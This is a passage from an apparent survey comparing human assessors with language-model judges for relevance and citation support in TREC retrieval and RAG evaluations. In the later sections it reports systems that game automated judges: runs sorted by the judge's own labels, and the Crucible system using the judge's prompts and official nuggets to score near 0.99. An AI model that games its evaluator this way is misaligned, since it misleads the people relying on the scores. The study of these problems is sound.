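These figures do not prove that a model is worse than a second person, whose labels might reorder the best runs just as much. Neither year's data include a second human ranking to compare with. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that, with 27 topics, chance could have affected the results. But they are right that the overall tau of 0.89 cannot support claims about the leading systems.

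### A judge that resembles the systems

Soboroff argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A search system and an automated judge both predict which documents are relevant. If the judge's predictions become the official labels, a system that makes the same predictions gets the highest possible score.

Suppose a judge mislabels 10 passages out of 100. A system that classifies all 100 correctly agrees with the judge on only 90, so it scores lower than a copy of the judge, which agrees on all 100. Soboroff calls this a "ceiling on performance" because the evaluation counts any improvement on the judge as error.

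Human labels also limit the performance a test collection can measure, as the relabelling of the 2019 collection showed. But any developer can build the judging model, or one much like it, into a search system, which isn't possible with a NIST assessor.

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues considered two reasons why this might not matter. The judge might be too expensive to use for searching, or it might have information that the systems lack. They noted that the cost argument fails if the judge only has to reorder a few documents, and the argument has weakened further since then. Fernandes and Pereira used Jev both to judge relevance and to reorder 1,000 results for each of 50 queries.

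Clarke and Dietz tested the danger with a real submission to TREC 2024. Clarke's team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best passages in pairs. Their prompt differed from UMBRELA's. The resulting run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human assessors' labels.

They also sorted each submitted run by UMBRELA's own grades, to simulate every team adopting the judge. This generally improved the runs according to the human labels, so developers have a good reason to do it. But UMBRELA could no longer rank the runs reliably.

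| Tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' | Original runs | Runs sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 5 | | −0.40 |

Twelve of the sorted runs had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. Once every run is sorted by UMBRELA's labels, scoring with those labels cannot detect ordering mistakes, and the scores differ only because the runs found different passages. The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same labels for sorting and scoring. A team that sorted with a different model or prompt would match UMBRELA's labels less closely.

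Balog and colleagues also tested whether language-model judges favour rankers based on language models. Seven such rankers reordered the first 100 results from BM25, a word-matching formula, for each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. The researchers also created "oracle" rankings by sorting the results by their human labels and, in some cases, then swapping a few good results with bad ones. The best oracles scored above all the rankers on the human labels, but the rankers came first when the larger Gemini models judged the results. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards rankers based on language models.

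The scores suggest a different explanation for at least part of the result. These are nDCG values for 2019:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| Ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

BM25, which contains no language model, gained as much as the Gemini ranker. Only the oracle scored lower, and it was built from the human labels that the judge replaced. A second human assessor would also disagree with some of those labels and give the oracle a lower score, so the test cannot distinguish favouritism from ordinary disagreement. Still, the Gemini ranker's gain is more striking than BM25's because the ranker had much less room to improve.

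Meng and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing judges with one another. They used eight re-rankers from three families both as rankers and as judges. Each judge tended to score its own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA scored itself highest and the 13-billion version second, while the larger version reversed that order, so at least one of the two orderings must be wrong.

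Some of this preference follows from the method. RankLLaMA sorts passages by a numerical score, and as a judge it labels every passage above a certain score relevant, so it always ranks the passages it labels relevant above the others it has judged. That doesn't explain why judges also favor other models from their own family, or why judges from the two older families placed the third family, Rank1, much lower than themselves and sometimes close to BM25.

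A language model judge can be biased towards a ranker's choices without being biased towards machine-written text. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not score the rewritten versions higher.

Bias can also produce false findings of significance. Balog and colleagues compare two rankers that use the same method, one built on Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other on Google's older FLAN-UL2. With human labels, the two did not differ significantly in either year, and the FLAN-UL2 version scored slightly higher in 2020. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the Gemini version scored significantly higher in both years. The opposite error occurred with another pair of rankers in 2019, when one had a highly significant lead with human labels (p < 0.001) that disappeared with the judge's labels. These examples don't establish how often such errors occur.

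### Is it enough to match another person?

People disagree so much that it seems unfair to require a model to agree with an assessor more closely than a second assessor would. In a cautious version of this argument, *NormasTCU* says that model labels may be a stable basis for ranking systems, at least by some measures, if an evaluation can have only one human judge.

The argument works for single labels but not for rankings, which also depend on whether errors repeat from topic to topic. Suppose P truly leads Q by 0.05. Each judge has a personal tendency that shifts this gap towards one system or the other, and these shifts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. On any single topic, a model with such a tendency is exactly as reliable as a person. Over 50 topics, the results differ greatly depending on how many judges share the work:

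| Who judges the 50 topics | Typical error in the average gap | Chance that Q comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, one topic each | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| 10 people, five topics each | 0.032 | 6% |
| One person or one model | 0.100 | 31% |
| Five models with independent tendencies | 0.045 | 13% |
| Five models with tendencies correlated at 0.8 | 0.092 | 29% |

When 50 people judge, their individual tendencies largely cancel out, whereas a single model's error stays at 0.10 however many topics there are. The same is true of a single person, but evaluations seldom ask one person to judge every topic.

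The table assumes that a judge's tendency is the same on every topic, which is too pessimistic. At TREC 2024, UMBRELA's ranking agreed more closely with the assessors' as topics were added, so much of the model's error did vary from topic to topic. The danger is an error that consistently favours one system, such as a preference for the choices of similar models. People can share tendencies too, especially if they follow the same guidelines.

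The number of changed labels is a poor guide to how much the ranking of systems will change. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) took several collections and kept only the relevant passages that GPT-4.1 labelled as containing evidence for an answer. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, this removed 81% of the relevant labels, but the ranking changed no more than it might have if the same number had been removed at random. In TREC-COVID it removed only 57%, yet tau fell to 0.38, which was clearly more disruption than random removal usually caused. The removed passages had supplied 48% of one system's original score and 14% of another's. These labels changed because the criterion for relevance changed, but labelling errors that affected systems this unevenly would disrupt a ranking in the same way.

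A panel of models helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fröbe, Parry and others, which found that model assessors agree more with one another than with human assessors. The models may share errors, in which case a panel would be little better than a single model, or they may apply the written grades more consistently than people do. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need several people's labels for the same passages, which Upadhyay and colleagues had neither the time nor the budget to collect in 2024.

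## How consistently do people judge whether a source supports a claim?

People agree more often about whether a source supports a claim than about whether a document is relevant, at least when researchers have trained them and selected the claim to check. Without that help, the judgement is less reliable than it looks. In a large study at TREC 2024, a second reader rechecked pairs of claims and sources on which a NIST assessor and a language model had disagreed, and chose the assessor's label only about a third of the time.

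### The "according to" test

The usual test of citation support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). A sentence passes if a reader would accept it with the words "according to the source" in front. They call such a sentence Attributable to Identified Sources. The source doesn't have to be right, so a sentence that repeats a source's mistake passes.

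Suppose a source says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album was released" counts as supported, because a reader can work out his age from the dates. In a harder example, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence gives the length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The formal definition refers to a "generic hearer" who accepts the statement with "a chosen level of confidence", so it leaves open how much a reader may infer.

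The reader also has to know what the sentence means. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked without the question it answers. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had raters decide whether they understood the answer before seeing the source, and then whether the source supported all of it. A single unsupported detail meant the answer failed. For example, an answer that described "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a song from the 1945 musical Carousel failed because the source named the musical but not the year.

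### From labels to scores

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned the test into two measures for whole answers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. When 34 annotators applied these measures to four AI search engines in early 2023, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%.

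The annotators labelled each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation that gave partial support counted towards precision only if the statement's citations together supported all of it and none did so alone. For example, if one page links cycling to a healthier heart and another links it to lower cholesterol, both count towards precision for a sentence that claims both benefits.

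*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that replaced the annotators with an entailment model, trained to detect whether one text implies another. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts nine studies that reused it. The entailment model outputs only yes or no, so a citation that supports half of a sentence gets no credit unless other citations support the rest.

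TREC gives half a point for partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring with a three-sentence answer. The passage cited for the first sentence partly supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third sentence cites nothing.

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.50

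Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the same answer has a precision of 1/2 = 0.50 and a recall of 1/3 = 0.33. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that accepts any citation that at least partly supports its claim. That rule would make precision 1.00. Three published definitions of citation precision therefore give 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 for the same labels.

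Researchers can also omit the distinction between full and partial support when they summarise their results. The abstract of *SimInter* by Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026), a paper on simulated users, reports that people found 94.3% of a system's claims "supported or partially supported". A few paragraphs later, the paper describes 94% of the claims simply as supported.

### Support and faithfulness

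A cited source can support a statement even if the model never used that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes support from citation faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the source it cites. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from what it learned in training and then cited a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The answer and the citation are the same either way, so an assessor who reads both can judge only whether the document supports the answer. To learn whether the model relied on the document, researchers have to change the document and run the model again, or examine the model's internal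 workings.

Wallat and colleagues tried the experimental approach on Command R+, a Cohere model for answering from retrieved text. They took short phrases that the model had given citations for, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to a different passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

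A bare phrase adds no evidence, so the results suggest that the model often matches words when it chooses citations. But the paper's abstract overstates this by describing up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, and the experiment does not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the statement before the alteration.

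### Agreement among trained people

Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, and five of them judged each output. In a pilot, the raters had to justify every label in writing, and the researchers used the common mistakes to improve the instructions. The table shows how well the raters agreed on whether a source supported the output. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, but it can handle more than two raters.

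| Material | Pairs of raters that agree | Alpha | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 88–89% | 0.76–0.79 | 73 seconds |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | 194 seconds |
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 264 seconds |

These alphas are far above the kappas of 0.28 to 0.47 that Parry and colleagues found for two-grade relevance judgments. The comparison is biased in favour of support judgments, because the raters had already set aside outputs they could not understand. Agreement was lowest for the summaries, which took the longest to check.

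Part of the raters' agreement with each other may also come from a shared convention about what counts as support. Two of the researchers labelled 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries themselves and settled their differences by discussion. Individual raters matched the researchers' labels on 78% of the answers and 86% of the summaries, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.61. The researchers were stricter. For example, one answer described a charity founded by John Mayer, but the source called the founder only "Mayer". The raters accepted this, but the researchers did not because the source didn't establish that this was John Mayer. Both conventions are defensible, and people trained in the same one will agree with each other.

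Lawyers make a similar judgement when they check whether a cited case is "on point", meaning that it supports the legal proposition it is cited for. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, had three legal analysts label ten citations from court opinions and ten from legal briefs. Some citations were genuine, and in others Verma swapped the case or the page. All three agreed on nine of the ten citations from opinions and eight of the ten from briefs, yet kappa for the briefs was −0.07.

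Verma regards kappa as unstable when one label dominates and instead reports AC1, which is 0.88 for the court opinions and 0.85 for the briefs. But the published figures for the briefs imply that 28 of the 30 labels were the same and that the other two were on different citations. No two analysts gave the rarer label to the same citation, so this sample contains no evidence that they can agree on it. The labels for the court opinions were more mixed, and the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.85, which is excellent agreement but based on only ten citations.

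### The TREC 2024 support study

The study by Thakur and colleagues is far larger, but it mainly compares people with a model. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged 45 submissions on 36 topics. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, more than the assessors had time to read, so they and GPT-4o judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. This gave 10,907 sentence-passage pairs. The assessors judged 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels and the other 14 with the labels shown. GPT-4o's prompt described the three levels of support and included the "according to" test.

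Working from scratch, the assessors chose the same label as the model for 56% of 6,742 pairs. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Model: full | Model: partial | Model: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

Kappa between the model's and the assessor's labels is 0.33. In about five of every six disagreements, one of the two labels is "partial support". The other is full support in 18.7% of all pairs and no support in 17.9%. The most common disagreement is over passages that the model labeled partial support and the assessor labeled no support. Counting partial support as no support raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47, so much of the disagreement comes from having a middle grade.

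The model was also more lenient, labelling 18% of the pairs "no support" while assessors labelled 35%. Their flag-specific agreement on that label was 0.52, and the difference in rates meant it could not have exceeded 0.68. Both sets of labels still ranked the submissions similarly, with a run-level tau above 0.79.

### Who was right in the disputes?

Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disputed pairs per topic, 537 in all, to find out which judgments were right. Another person judged these pairs from scratch, and a second language model, Llama-3.1 405B, also judged them.

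| Topics | Second person chose the assessor's label | Second person chose GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor worked from scratch | 31% | 51% |
| Assessor saw GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for judging support. Their result does challenge the practice of treating assessors' labels as the truth. But the sample contains only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed, so the percentages don't show how often the second person would agree with either one overall. If this person confirmed 90% of the labels on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, agreement over all the pairs judged from scratch would be about 73% with the model and 64% with the assessor, a much smaller difference than in the table.

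The second person may simply have been more lenient than the assessors. GPT-4o had given the higher grade in 70% of the disputes over labels assigned from scratch, so a lenient reader would side with it more often even without reading more carefully. Consistent with this explanation, the second person labelled half of the sampled pairs "full support", whereas the assessors had labelled 47% of them "no support". One additional reader is not enough to determine whether the second person was more accurate or just more lenient.

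Llama-3.1's agreement with GPT-4o is even weaker evidence that GPT-4o's labels are right. On the pairs judged from scratch, Llama-3.1's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the second person. Both models labelled about half of the sample "partial support", which neither group of people did. Both may tend to choose the middle grade whenever a passage is on the right subject.

Thakur and colleagues found clear mistakes by both human assessors and GPT-4o. One sentence stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the cited passage gave both ages. The assessor labelled it "no support", presumably after missing the line. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or treated police and security specialists as the same thing. It also gave "partial support" to passages that shared a theme with the sentence but supported none of it.

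### Seeing the model's label first

When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, they matched it on 72% of the pairs, and kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.57. One likely reason is anchoring, since an assessor who hesitates between two grades may keep the one on the screen. The same may have happened when assessors corrected a model's relevance grades.

The breakdown of the disputes fits this explanation. Disputes involving partial support fell from 37% of all pairs to 20%, while those between full and no support stayed at 7–8%. Thakur and colleagues also think assessors went along with the model unless its mistake was obvious.

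Seeing the model's label might also have helped assessors by prompting them to look again for a line they had missed. If so, there should have been fewer pairs in which the model found full support and the assessor found none. There is no sign of this, since the share of such pairs was 5.9% when assessors judged from scratch and 6.3% when they saw the label. However, the two conditions used different topics, and the 14 judged with the label visible may have been easier, so it is unclear how much of the increase in agreement is due to anchoring. The 72% should still not count as independent agreement, because those assessors had seen the model's label.

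### Deciding what to check

People seem to disagree more about what the claim is than about whether a source supports it. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, studied answers that cite moments in videos and recordings. Two annotators split the sentences into single facts and decided which of them could be checked against the material, agreeing on 73.7% of these decisions. They agreed 86.1% of the time on whether the cited moment supported the fact, compared with 82.2% in Liu and colleagues' study of search engines. The researchers kept every fact that either annotator considered checkable, including 216 that a stricter rule would have dropped.

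Hwang and colleagues noticed the same problem with "deep research" systems, which write long reports from many sources. Experts picked five to eight central claims in each report and checked their citations, while a language model chose for itself which claims to check. The experts and the model agreed on which of two reports had better citations only 50% to 63% of the time. In a follow-up study, both judged the same claims, and agreement was 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier figures come from comparing whole reports. All of these figures measure agreement between experts and a model, which was usually more lenient, so they don't show how well experts agree with each other.

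How a sentence is split into claims affects its score, even when assessors agree on which facts the source supports. Suppose a sentence contains three facts and its source supports two of them. Judged whole, the sentence scores 0.5 on the TREC scale for partial support, or 0 under a rule that requires full support. Split into three claims, it scores 2/3 under either rule. Liu and colleagues kept sentences whole and required a citation for every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic". An evaluator who exempts common knowledge would get a different recall for the same answer.

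### How the causes differ from those for relevance

A line in the source can sometimes settle a dispute about support, as with the ages of Swift and Jonas, but no document can show what an unknown searcher wanted. Error therefore probably explains more of the disagreement about support than of the disagreement about relevance, although nobody has measured the share. Even so, Rashkin and colleagues' experts marked some cases as "either option acceptable".

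Relevance assessors disagree about how much useful content a document needs, and support assessors disagree about how much of a sentence a passage must cover. Another sentence in the TREC study stated that Swift became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. The passage quoted an unnamed source who said that she was now "way less naive". GPT-4o labeled this partial support, while the assessor labeled it no support. A reader has to infer that the change came with maturity and affected her choice of partners. Assessors need a rule about such inferences, which the three-level scale does not provide.

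Missing context matters more for support than for relevance because a citation may point to a very small piece of text. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 statements to test an automated judge. Their labels matched the judge's 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, after they counted partial support as no support for recall. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that the size of the citation changed the task. When it covered only one or two sentences, they often had to read further to judge the claim, for instance because the cited sentence named a person but did not contain the fact about him. When it covered 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. Two assessors can therefore reach opposite labels without misreading anything if only one of them reads beyond the cited sentence.

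An assessor's knowledge can also affect judgments of relevance and support differently. In the 1967 experiments on relevance, people who knew the subject agreed somewhat more. When judging support, an assessor who knows that a claim is true may not notice that the source doesn't contain it. One TREC assessor gave "full support" to a sentence about Swift dating the singer Harry Styles soon after a break-up, although the passage did not support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on memory in such cases.

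Expertise may also make people more demanding. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed with the model about which report's claims were better supported 63% of the time for questions near their field, but 53% of the time for questions they had written about their own research. Hwang and colleagues suggest that specialists have firmer expectations of how thoroughly a claim should be supported. These percentages come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two sets of questions also differed.

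## Do rankings of systems that write cited answers survive disagreement too?

Rankings of answer-writing systems usually stay largely the same when the judge changes, as do rankings of search systems. The evidence for answer-writing systems is more limited, though, because the studies that compare human judges with each other date from when systems returned short snippets of text, and recent studies mostly compare human judges with language models.

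### Short answers at TREC

In 1999, the eighth TREC included the first large evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, used it to test whether the methods for evaluating document retrieval also suit question answering. For each question, a system returned a ranked list of snippets and scored one divided by the rank of the first correct snippet.

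Several assessors judged each answer, so the organisers could again build many label sets, each using one assessor per question. According to NIST, the rankings from a sample of 1,000 such sets had a mean tau of 0.963 with one another and 0.956 with the ranking from adjudicated labels, in which the assessors' differences had been settled. On average, 15 of roughly 820 pairs of runs changed order in the first comparison and 18 in the second. Adjudication therefore changed the ranking very little.

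### Disagreement about what is vital

Definition questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" are closer to what AI systems answer now, because a good answer has several parts. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight runs, in which two assessors judged every response in two ways. They first gave it marks out of ten for content and organisation. Then each assessor listed nuggets, which are short facts that a response either contains or lacks, and decided which were vital to a good definition. Later evaluations called the others "okay", worth having but not essential.

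For Reeve, one assessor listed six nuggets. Three were vital, covering his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment. A response with two of these had a recall of 2/3. The other three nuggets, rated okay, did not count towards recall, but every nugget in a response, vital or okay, allowed it another 100 characters before it lost points for length. The F score combined recall with this length penalty and gave recall far more weight.

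With marks out of ten, the two assessors put four of the 28 pairs of runs in opposite order, which gives a tau of 0.71. With nuggets, they disagreed only on the order of two runs that were almost tied, which gives a tau of 0.93. Asking about specific facts seems to have made the judgements more repeatable, although eight runs is a very small sample. The scores still depended on who judged, as all eight runs scored 0.035 to 0.109 higher with the second assessor.

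Definition questions joined the main evaluation in 2003, with 50 questions and 54 runs. Because the scores were noisy, two runs had to differ by more than 0.1 in F score for 95% confidence that the higher one was better, according to an estimate by Voorhees (2003) in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*, cited by Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. In the pilot, the runs in third to fifth place were only 0.013 apart.

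Lin and Demner-Fushman also tried a simple automated judge that counted how many words of each nugget appeared in a snippet. Its ranking of the 2003 runs had a tau of 0.88 with the official ranking. It reversed 81 of 1,431 pairs of runs, but the official scores in those pairs differed by at most 0.061, which is small enough to be noise. Since counting words is enough to reach 0.88, a similar tau for a language model is weak evidence that the model judges individual answers well.

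The split between vital and okay nuggets was a major source of disagreement. For a question about the Cassini space probe, the assessor marked the model of the launch rocket as vital but the aim of learning how the solar system formed as only okay. Another assessor could easily have done the opposite. The choice matters most when a question has few vital nuggets. For the F-16 fighter, the only vital nugget was that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so a system that left this out scored zero whatever else it reported. The median score was zero for 22 of the 50 questions in 2003 and for 41 of the 64 in 2004.

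In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) had nine more people label the official nuggets as vital or okay, giving ten opinions on each. In their "nugget pyramid", a nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Suppose a question has three nuggets, and ten people call the first vital, five call the second vital and two call the third vital. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so an answer with only the last two nuggets has a recall of 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.41. Using only the official assessor's labels, the same answer would score zero if the first nugget were the only one marked vital.

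| Mean tau | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official ranking and one other person's | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pyramid ranking and one person's | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The pyramid represents the ten people better than the official assessor does, partly because each of them helped to build it. Adding a second person brought a significant improvement, but adding more did not.

These values probably overstate how stable the rankings were. The nine people did not write their own nuggets or decide which answers contained them, so only one of three kinds of disagreement could affect the result. Lin and Demner-Fushman also repeat Voorhees's warning that an evaluation with so many zero scores looks more stable than it is, because the scores have little room to vary.

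### Nuggets for written answers

TREC's 2025 track used nuggets to judge whether answers contained what they should. Four language models drafted nuggets from the passages labelled at least "related" to a topic, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts and removed duplicates. NIST's assessors edited the merged list, rewriting or splitting some nuggets and changing which were marked vital, and mapped each nugget to one part of the request. They then read each answer and decided whether it supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

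The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. In the example about sport and society, the sample answer fully supports one of the three vital nuggets, the one about unequal pay for athletes, and only partly supports the other two, so it scores 1/3. A second measure counts how many parts of the request have at least one fully supported nugget.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared the assessors' ranking with three others, in which models did more and more of the work. The values below are approximate because they come from their published scores, which are rounded to two decimals.

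| Work done by models | Tau with the assessors' ranking | Pairs reversed, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching nuggets to answers | 0.84 | 14 |
| Matching, and nuggets without human editing | 0.78 | 19 |
| Both, and the relevance labels that select passages for nuggets | 0.82 | 15 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that agreement was highest when models only did the matching and lowest when they did everything. The first claim fits the table, but the second doesn't, since the fully automatic ranking came slightly closer to the assessors' than the one that kept human relevance labels. All these differences are small, at most five pairs.

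Comparing each ranking with the next shows the effect of a single change. Automating the matching reversed 14 pairs of systems, dropping the human editing reversed 12, and replacing the relevance labels reversed 15. No change clearly affects the ranking more than the others, and some of their effects cancel out. The second measure supports this. Automating only the matching lowered agreement more than automating both the matching and the nuggets, which is hard to explain unless chance plays a large part.

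When GPT-4.1 replaced the assessors in matching the same nuggets to the same answers, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.34. But the increase ranged from 0.03 for one run to 0.16 for another, which moved from sixth place to third. The two best runs also swapped places.

These results cover only 22 topics and 20 runs from eight groups, out of 76 runs submitted. The rest include most of the likely leaders, since the assessors judged by hand only two of the twelve runs that scored highest when GPT-4.1 did the matching. The assessors' own ranking also depended partly on models, because they edited nuggets that models had drafted. There was no second group of assessors, so we can't tell whether another person would have reversed fewer than 14 pairs.

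### Support for the citations

For citation support, the manual judgments cover more runs but fewer topics. NIST's assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, both judged 55 runs on 17 topics, checking only the first source cited for each sentence. The published weighted recall scores imply a tau of about 0.84, in line with the 2024 study, where tau was above 0.79. Among the assessors' ten highest-ranked runs, tau was still 0.82, so the agreement here did not depend on easy comparisons between strong and weak runs.

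GPT-OSS was again the more lenient judge, and unevenly so. It raised the average from about 0.42 to 0.55, but single runs gained anywhere from 0.02 to 0.31. The run with the largest gain went from 17th place to sixth. By the assessors' labels it was 0.22 behind another run, and by the model's labels it was slightly ahead:

| | NIST's assessors | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the largest gain | 0.48 | 0.79 |
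| A run the assessors preferred | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Anyone choosing between these two would make opposite choices depending on the judge, despite the high overall tau.

The choice of measure can affect a run's rank far more than the choice of judge. One run ranked first for support whether the assessors or GPT-OSS judged it, but last of the 20 runs for vital nuggets, with a score of 0.06. Its sentences matched their sources but contained almost none of the information needed to answer the topics.

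### Testing whether a change helped

Developers often compare two versions of one system to see whether a change improved its answers. This is a harder test than ranking many systems because the two versions usually score nearly the same. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the result of such a comparison depends on the judge.

They changed the passages given to the model that writes the answer. For 18 topics from TREC 2025, they removed retrieved passages that GPT-4.1 had graded as lacking evidence for an answer and replaced them with lower-ranked passages that passed. For comparison, they removed the same number of passages at random, matched as far as possible for relevance grade, rank and length. They repeated the random version 20 times per topic and averaged the results. Gemma3-27B wrote all the answers.

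Two people who did not know which passages came from which version checked whether the filter worked as intended. Of 15 passages that only the filter kept, both found useful evidence in 14. Of 15 that only a random version kept, one person found it in 11 and the other in 12. The filter helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain with only 15 passages on each side.

Two automated judges then scored exactly the same answers by the share of vital nuggets they fully supported.

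| | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the filter | +0.029 | 0.000 |
| 95% interval | +0.005 to +0.052 | −0.016 to +0.017 |
| Topics improved, of 18 | 13 | 8 |

A developer who used Qwen as the judge would adopt the filter, but would conclude that it did nothing if the judge were Claude. The two judges agreed on the direction of the effect for only 8 of the 18 topics, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.26.

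One significant result and one insignificant result do not by themselves prove that two judges disagree, but the published intervals and correlation imply that the gap between these judges is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No person scored the answers, so we don't know whether either judge is right. Qwen's result was also fragile, because its scores showed no reliable gain in citation support or when okay nuggets counted too.

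Other conclusions in the same study held under both judges. Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether choosing a search system by evidence labels, instead of ordinary relevance labels, led to better answers. When the prompt asked the writing model to cover many distinct facts, choosing by evidence labels improved the answers' scores by 0.058 with Qwen as judge and 0.032 with Claude. With a standard prompt, the scores showed no improvement under either judge.

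### Systems that know the nuggets

In the studies above, the systems had no access to the labels the judges used. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested what happens when they do. Their system, Crucible, drafts its own nuggets for a request, finds sentences in the retrieved documents that cover them, and assembles these sentences into a cited report. The test used 19 requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track. For each request, assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets without help from a language model. An automated judge checked which of these nuggets a report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

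The researchers then gave Crucible two kinds of inside information. The judge's prompts let it discard any sentence the judge would reject, which raised its citation support score by 18% to 20%. Using the assessors' nuggets instead of its own drafts raised its nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures, including citation support.

Dietz and colleagues do not regard this as real progress. They read two reports on the same request, one from the basic system and one from the version with inside information, and could not agree which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy, so part of the gain may be genuine, but we can't tell how much from a single pair of reports.

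This can happen even when a system has no access to the official nuggets. Crucible sometimes guessed one, such as how much a court ordered Bayer to pay the plaintiff Dewayne Johnson. Guessing should be easier when language models draft the official list, as in the 2025 track, because a system can use the same models to predict the list.

A near-perfect score also means less when the nuggets reflect one person's view of a good answer. Suppose two assessors each list 15 nuggets for a request and have ten in common. A system that writes only to the first list scores 15/15 = 1.00 with the first assessor and 10/15 = 0.67 with the second. A system that knows neither list but covers 12 nuggets on each scores 0.80 both times. The first system therefore leads by 0.20 on the first assessor's list but trails by 0.13 on the second's. The old experiments on swapping assessors did not include systems built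 around one assessor's labels, so their high taus don't show that rankings would remain stable with such systems.

Early results from TREC 2025 suggest that the problem occurs in practice. One track used the automated judge whose prompts Crucible had used. There, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all versions ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In the track with human support labels, three versions scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tracks set different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the automated judge could no longer separate the versions, while human assessors could. GPT-OSS, whose prompts Crucible had not used, ranked what appear to be the same three runs in the same order as the assessors.

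### How far the classic result carries over

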